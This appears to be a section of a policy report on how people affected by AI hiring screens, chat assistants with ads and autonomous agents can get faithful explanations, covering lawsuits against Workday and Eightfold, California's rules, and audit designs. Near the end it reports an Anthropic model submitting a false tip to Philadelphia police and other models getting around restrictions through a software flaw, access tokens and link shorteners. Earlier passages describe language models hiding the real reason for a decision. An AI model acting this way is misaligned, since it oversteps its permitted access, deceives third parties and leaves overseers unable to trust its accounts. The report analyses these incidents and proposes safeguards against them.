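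These experiments don't show that people are usually wrong about themselves. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations where they expected people to be mistaken, and *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, argues that the stockings experiment doesn't show that introspection is untrustworthy. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues had people make 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, and then state how much each of nine features had mattered. The stated weights closely matched those revealed by their choices, with average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 for homes and 0.57 for films. People also judged their own weights more accurately than paid observers who had seen all their choices.

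But the participants were choosing by features anyone would consider relevant, such as the size of a home. A manager who prefers one name to another is more like the shoppers with the stockings, because few people would consider a name a reason to interview someone. The language models in Arcuschin's tests failed similarly, leaving out the embarrassing reason and giving respectable ones instead.

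The employer's reply therefore has some force, but a model has one practical advantage over a manager. A company can have the model judge Martin's CV, then judge it afresh as Martina's, and repeat the test a thousand times, whereas nobody can make a manager forget the first reading.

### What has to come with the explanation

The evidence an affected person needs depends on what made the decision. When fixed rules or a scoring formula decide and a language model only writes the letter, the company knows the real reasons and should give them to the model. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) found that when language models had to work out for themselves which factors had driven a credit-risk score, their rankings generally agreed poorly with those from standard methods. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) warns that a fluent but unfounded reason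 for refusing credit can be more persuasive than the correct one.

The letter also has to include enough of the reasons. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a family that applies for public housing in the United States with assets above the $100,000 limit and a home it could live in. Either fact alone makes the family ineligible. A language model's explanation mentioned only the assets, so a family that followed it would bring its assets below the limit, apply again and be refused again.

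Arunkumar tested 20 models on refusals like this one. In 92% to 99% of cases where several rules applied, the strongest models named enough of the reasons that a person who acted on them would get a different decision. The smallest models did so in 23% to 70% of cases. All the models did worse when four or more separate reasons applied. The stated reasons were usually true, so checking their truth did not reveal that others were missing. Arunkumar recommends building the explanation from the rules themselves and testing whether a person who acts on it would get a different decision.

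If the language model makes the decision, as in Martin's case, there are no such rules to copy from. The Dutch data protection authority's draft guidance already rules out relying on the model's own account. Martin would need the company to keep his application, the instructions it gave the model and the exact version it used, so that a reviewer could run his case again, 100 times as Martin and 100 times as Martina. If Martin got an interview 20 times and Martina 60 times, the company would have to explain the difference, whatever was in the letter. Martin would need the results of the same test across many applicants too, because an effect of 3 points may not show in a single case. He would also need a person with the power to reconsider his application.

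These tests find only the factors that somebody thinks to try. Martin's name is an obvious factor to try, but his hobby or how formally he writes might not be.

The man with the chatbot can try a simple version himself. He can start several new conversations, with any memory of earlier ones switched off, and ask about the referendum without mentioning his children. If schools hardly come up, the chatbot probably brought them up before because he had mentioned his children, whatever reason it gave when he asked.

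## AI agents that screen, contact and persuade people

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions by itself, such as sending messages, ranking applicants or buying goods. A job applicant screened by an employer's agent usually sees only the result, so they can't repeat the process the way the man with the chatbot can repeat a conversation he took part in.

Suppose Priya applies for a job as a stock manager at a Californian retailer. The retailer's AI agent handles all 400 applications up to the interview stage, using software from two other companies.

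| Step | Who runs it | What happened to Priya |
|---|---|---|
| Matching CVs to the job ad | A hiring software company | She scored 3.5 out of 5, because her CV mentioned "stock control" and the ad asked for "inventory management" |
| Emailing questions to the best 60 | The retailer's agent | The email arrived on Friday evening and she answered on Monday |
| Ranking the 60 | A third company's language model | She came 14th, partly because of her slow reply |
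| Interviewing | A recruiter | The recruiter saw the top ten |

Priya's rejection email reads, "Other candidates were a closer match." Other candidates did score higher, but she would have got an interview if she had used the phrase in the ad or answered on Friday. The software company could find out that the phrase mattered, and the retailer has a record of her late reply. The recruiter knows only which ten candidates ranked highest. Even if all of them are honest, none can give Priya a faithful explanation until someone combines what they know.

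If Priya writes back to ask why, the same agent may answer. The retailer wants to keep her as a customer and may have told the agent to be encouraging, so she could get a pleasant reply that is no more informative than the first.

### The lawsuits against Workday and Eightfold

Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, after employers that used its hiring platform rejected more than 100 of his applications. According to a 2024 court order, one rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. Unlike Kyle Behm, who at least heard that he had scored "red", Mobley had little information about why he was rejected except the time on an email.

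The plaintiff alleges that Workday's software discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday is not the employer, but the court let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted on employers' behalf. In June 2026 a judge again ruled that Workday must face claims about screening at other companies, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports.

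The case is now about whether applicants can sue as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse larger ones that would also cover race, sex and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday argues that the case concerns three different features. One compares a CV with a job posting, another measures how well an application fits, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two companies built these features and trained them on different data, and that each employer switches them on and configures them for itself. It also says that recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject.

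To belong to the age group, a person must show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. Workday says there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority of those who joined. That may be right, but applicants could hardly have gathered the evidence, because employers don't normally tell people which software processed their CV. Workday also says that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This weakens the claim that the software caused the rejections, but it also means that nobody could tell from a rejection whether the software had been involved. A sentence in each email, such as "Workday's software ranked your application", would have settled the question for each person years ago.

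The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that if Workday wins, the age claims will become individual suits. Few rejected applicants could afford one. The court has not decided whether the software discriminates.

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued another hiring platform, Eightfold, on different grounds in January 2026. Both have technical backgrounds and applied for jobs through the platform in 2025, but neither got an interview. They argue that Eightfold compiled reports on them without following the rules for such reports in the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the 1970 law on credit files. As AI Law Wiki's *Kistler v Eightfold AI Inc* explains, they don't have to prove that the software was biased.

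According to their complaint, Eightfold added information from sources such as LinkedIn and GitHub to what applicants submitted, scored each person from 0 to 5 on their likelihood of success, and filtered out low scorers before any human saw their applications. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the company allegedly gave people labels such as "team player" or "introvert". *Job-Seekers Sue Eightfold AI for "Gatekeeping" Resumes* (2026) quotes Kistler as telling the *New York Times* that "they're not giving me any feedback, so I can't address the issue".

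If the court agrees with Kistler and Bhaumik, applicants will get roughly the same rights Dana has over her credit file. An employer would need an applicant's permission to obtain the report and would have to give her a copy before rejecting her because of it, and she could dispute mistakes. She would learn little from a score of 2.1 alone, but she could tell at once if Eightfold had attached somebody else's work history to her name.

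Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case in April 2026. It argues that the 1970 law does not apply to it because it only makes software that employers use internally to analyse information from applicants, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). The argument would be stronger if Eightfold looked only at what applicants had submitted, but the two sides dispute whether it does. It is unclear whether the court has ruled on the motion.

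### California's rules from January 2027

Priya will soon be entitled to information without having to sue anyone. Businesses in California that use "automated decisionmaking technology" for significant decisions must comply with new rules from 1 January 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). Significant decisions include those about finances, housing, education, employment and health care. The law firm Skadden (2025) notes that the final rules leave out advertising, which an earlier draft covered.

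A business must give people a notice before it uses the technology on them. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips lists what goes into it:

- the purpose of the technology
- how it works to make the decision, and how the business would decide without it
- how to opt out or, where the business is exempt from offering that, how to appeal to a human reviewer
- how to request information about one's own case
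- a statement that the business may not retaliate against people who use these rights

In Europe, CK had to find out about her score after the phone company refused her. Priya would know about the software before it ranked her, and could ask afterwards about its logic and how the retailer had used its output.

Opting out may leave Priya worse off, though. A recruiter with a ranked list of 399 people and one unranked CV could easily leave that CV unread. The notice should help her judge this, because it has to describe what happens to people who opt out.

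The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* explains that a decision counts as human only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, weighs it together with other information, and has the authority to change the decision. The retailer's recruiter may well have done this for the top ten people on the list. The recruiter did nothing for Priya, who came 14th, so the ranking seems to have replaced a human decision in her case. An employer could reply that the recruiter looked at the whole list and chose to stop at ten. Workday already tells the court that recruiters make the decisions, and employers who want to avoid the new rules will presumably say the same.

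Since 1 October 2026, employers in Connecticut cannot defend against a discrimination claim by blaming an AI system, according to Mills. New York City requires employers to have hiring software tested for bias every year and to tell candidates about it, with fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day. But a state audit in December 2025 found that the city was enforcing the law ineffectively, so many candidates may not be getting the required notices.

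### An assistant that recommends a product

Sofia has sore knees and asks a chat assistant which running shoes to buy. Unlike Priya, she chose to use the system, but she is also an affected person if someone pays to influence what it recommends.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for people on the free plan and the cheapest paid one. It said it would label the ads and place them apart from the answers, that advertisers would not see people's conversations, and that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers. People could also find out why they were seeing an ad, dismiss it, or switch off personalisation. Anthropic announced the same month that it would keep ads out of its assistant, Claude. Meta had already begun, in December 2025, to use people's conversations with its assistant to choose ads on Facebook and Instagram in most countries, so a remark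 about sore knees could affect which ads someone sees in another app weeks later.

Sofia can learn from a notice on a ChatGPT ad that she got it because she was asking about running shoes. This explanation is better than many of Meta's because the question she just typed is a specific reason, and she can see that it fits. European users should soon also be able to look up the ad in ChatGPT's public ad library.

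Sofia can't learn from either whether advertising affected the answer above the ad. OpenAI's promise that it doesn't matters more to her than the notice, since she is far more likely to rely on the recommendation than on a labelled ad. But she can't check the promise herself, because ChatGPT may recommend an advertiser's shoes simply because they are good.

*GenAI Advertising*, a 2024 study by Brian Tang and colleagues, tested a chatbot that worked personalised ads into its answers. The 179 participants used a version with labelled ads, unlabelled ads or no ads. They struggled to spot the ads and gave the unlabelled ones higher ratings, but once they knew about the ads, they found them manipulative and intrusive. The study measured opinions of the chatbot, not purchases, so it does not establish how much money people would have wasted. It suggests that a company could not rely on user complaints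 to learn that its assistant had started favouring sponsors.

Sofia could ask the assistant why it picked that pair. It might answer that the thick cushioning is good for sore knees, which is true of many shoes and makes her more likely to buy these. The explanation then becomes part of the sales pitch. A language model can also leave out a payment as easily as it leaves out an applicant's name, so the company should take the payment notice from its records of who paid and display it as fixed text that the model can't rewrite.

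An outside tester could also check the promise, if the company lets them switch the sponsorship off. Suppose they ask about running shoes in 200 conversations with the sponsorship on and 200 with it off. The assistant recommends the sponsor's shoes in 90 of the first set (45%) and 60 of the second (30%). If the sponsorship had no effect, a gap this large would occur by chance only about twice in a thousand tries.

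### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a website where the public can send the Philadelphia police information about killings, and falsely indicated that it might have information about one of the cases. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had instructed the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out.

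The website had classed the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so no detective spent time on it. The police learned about it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the police were angry about the delay. In a statement, they reminded technology companies that these cases involve "real victims, grieving families".

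Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) two days after telling the police. Besides submitting sensitive forms, its models had run commands on a server through a software flaw, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on what they could fetch. Anthropic calls the real-world impact minimal. It notified every government agency involved and briefed the White House.

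Nobody in this case was a user in the ordinary sense. Anthropic made the model, gave it the task and ran the test, so it clearly owed the police an explanation. The police mainly needed to know which tip was false, so that they could disregard it. They needed to know this within hours, because a tip that had reached a detective could have caused harm long before October.

Anthropic also explained most of the behaviours in its report as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. That fits the fee and the access token well but the false tip less well, because in that case the model seems to have been doing roughly what Anthropic had asked, on a page where it should have stopped. A complete explanation to the police would therefore have to include Anthropic's decision to let a model try out invented tasks on real websites.

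The public got a less complete account. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that Anthropic did not state how many incidents it found, how many transcripts it reviewed or how often the behaviours occurred. It also left most of the affected organisations unnamed, partly at their request and partly because naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons to withhold names, but they don't apply to the numbers. Still, outsiders would probably know nothing about most of these cases if Anthropic had not published them.

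Suppose another company's agent sends a false tip accusing a real man, and this time the tip reaches a detective. The man has no account with the company and has never heard of its agent. If the police question him, he can't ask for an explanation because he doesn't know who to ask, and the police may not know either. The explanations in the other cases all depend on the affected person at least knowing who treated them badly. An agent that contacts strangers would have to identify itself, name the company or person it acts for, and give a way to reach a human.

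### Article 50 and the developers' own standards

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act covers part of this. Companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them so that people learn, no later than their first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies must also mark AI-generated content in a form that machines can detect, though the Digital Omnibus gave providers of systems already on the market a few extra months to do so. The article also covers deepfakes, some published texts on matters of public interest, and systems that read people's emotions.

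If Priya had applied in Europe, Article 50 would have required the agent that emailed her to reveal that it was an AI. Sofia would get no notice because she already knows. The duty probably would not cover a form like the one in Philadelphia, since no person was on the other end when the model filled it in. Article 50 also does not require an agent to reveal who it works for or what it is trying to achieve. Yet that information helped voters in the Vienna experiment, whereas labelling messages as AI-written made no measurable difference.

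Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has also banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An assistant that persuades Sofia to buy the wrong pair of shoes would be very unlikely to meet that threshold.

The developers' own standards are broader. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which it uses to train Claude, says the model should not manipulate people or deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely wants to know. It also treats influencing someone in a way Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. This test is useful for the assistant that recommends shoes because it applies even when everything the assistant says about them is true. If Claude negotiates for someone, the constitution says it should be honest and considerate towards the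 other party without representing that party's interests.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values. They include honesty and transparency, human agency, and harm minimisation, but the most basic is faithfulness to human intent. A stranger an agent contacts has given it no instructions, so the stranger depends mostly on the other four values for protection. A 2025 version barred the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, which would not include the agenda of an advertiser or employer.

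Priya and Sofia can't enforce either document, and training does not guarantee that a model will follow them. The false tip is not a fair test of Anthropic's constitution, because Claude Haiku 4.5 came out in October 2025, before the constitution. But the model lied to the police even though its makers did not want it to.

### Four designs compared

| Design | What it lets the affected person do | What it depends on | Main cost |
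|---|---|---|---|
| A short reason with a route to a human | Correct a mistake and get a new decision | A reviewer with time and authority | Staff time, which rises with the number of requests |
| A logged record open to an auditor | Little directly, though it can prove that an agent handled her case | An auditor who reads it | Secure storage and the auditor's fee |
| A rerun with one fact changed | Test a suspicion about her own case | Saved inputs and the exact model version | Computing, and keeping old models available |
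| A limit on the agent's conduct | Avoid the harm without ever hearing of the agent | Enforcement by the developer or the company using the agent | Useful things the agent may no longer do |

Suppose Priya's retailer rejects 10,000 applicants a year and 300 of them ask for a person to review the decision. At 20 minutes each and $50 an hour, the reviews cost $5,000, or 50 cents per rejected applicant. That is cheap for a process that might have caught Priya's "stock control", but only because so few people ask. Applicants can have AI agents too, and if these requested a review of every rejection, the cost would rise to about $167,000. The retailer would then be tempted to have software do the reviews, so software would again be judging Priya's application.

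Reruns are more practical at scale. If one run of the ranking costs two cents, 200 runs of Priya's application cost $4, and 300 such tests cost $1,200. With agents, however, the retailer has to save not only the CV but also the match score, the emails, anything the agent looked up online and the other 59 applications, because Priya's rank depended on them. The retailer could then test whether Priya would have made the top ten if her reply had arrived on Friday, but not whether she would have replied sooner to an email sent on a Wednesday, because a rerun can't show how she would have behaved.

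A good log makes these reruns possible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes a record that follows a decision from the original data to its effects, with an entry for every handoff between agents. For Priya, the entries would show the score going to the retailer's agent, her answers going to the language model, and the ranking going to the recruiter. An auditor with thousands of these records might notice that the penalty for slow replies falls mostly on people who work at weekends or look after relatives, which none of them could have discovered from their own rejection. A log would also show whether an agent had ranked someone at all. Most of the 15,000 people in the Workday case apparently can't prove that one ranked them.

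A log helps only if someone reads it. Anthropic found most of its incidents by reviewing transcripts, but it didn't start the review until July, and the police still heard nothing until October.

Only a limit on what the agent could do would have prevented the false tip to the police. A simple rule could bar agents from submitting forms to the police or emergency services without a person's approval. This would also protect people who would never read a notice. But agents may get around the rule, as Claude did with other restrictions. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it is confident in its new monitoring tools, which it says blocked all the cases in its report. That result is encouraging, but the tools' designers presumably knew about those cases, and future cases may differ.

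The four designs work best for different people. Priya needs a reason and a person who can reconsider, and other applicants need the log. Sofia has no decision to appeal, so a rule against paid influence on answers would help her most, with reruns to check that the company obeys it. The police needed the agent not to send the tip.

### Objections from companies and applicants

An employer might worry that honest reasons will help applicants game the system. If Priya learns that "inventory management" scores better than "stock control", she will change her CV, and so will people who have never managed an inventory. This is a real problem, but mainly for employers that score words instead of experience, and applicants already share such tips. Employers can safely disclose criteria that are hard to fake, such as a qualification they can verify. As with Uber's detours, an employer could also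 keep the exact cut-off secret and still tell Priya that her reply time had counted against her.

Privacy is a harder problem. A log good enough for reruns holds the CVs and emails of hundreds of people, many of whom would rather the retailer deleted them. Priya should therefore see only the entries about herself, an auditor should see the rest, and the retailer should delete the records once the time for legal claims has passed. But keeping less data can hurt the people it is meant to protect. Workday argues that the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday had handed over contained no ages. Testing software for age discrimination requires knowing or estimating people's ages, so an auditor may need information that the employer should not have.

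Trade secrecy is a weaker objection to providing reruns and logs than to explaining the model in full. A tester who changes one fact and compares the outcomes does not need to see the code or the weights. In Europe, the ruling in CK's case also limits trade secret claims. With agents, though, three or four companies may each claim that their own step is secret, and Priya can't argue with all of them. The law could make the retailer answer for the whole chain and rely on its contracts with the other companies to get the information it needs.

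The last worry is that people will ignore the notices, as most people already ignore the "Sponsored" label on ads. Agents may soon send a person dozens of messages a day, too many for her to read a notice on each one. One remedy is to show notices only when she can act on them, such as when she is refused something, asked to pay or asked for personal information. Agents could also identify themselves in a standard format that her own software reads, so that it warns her only when, for instance, the agent recommending a product works for the seller.
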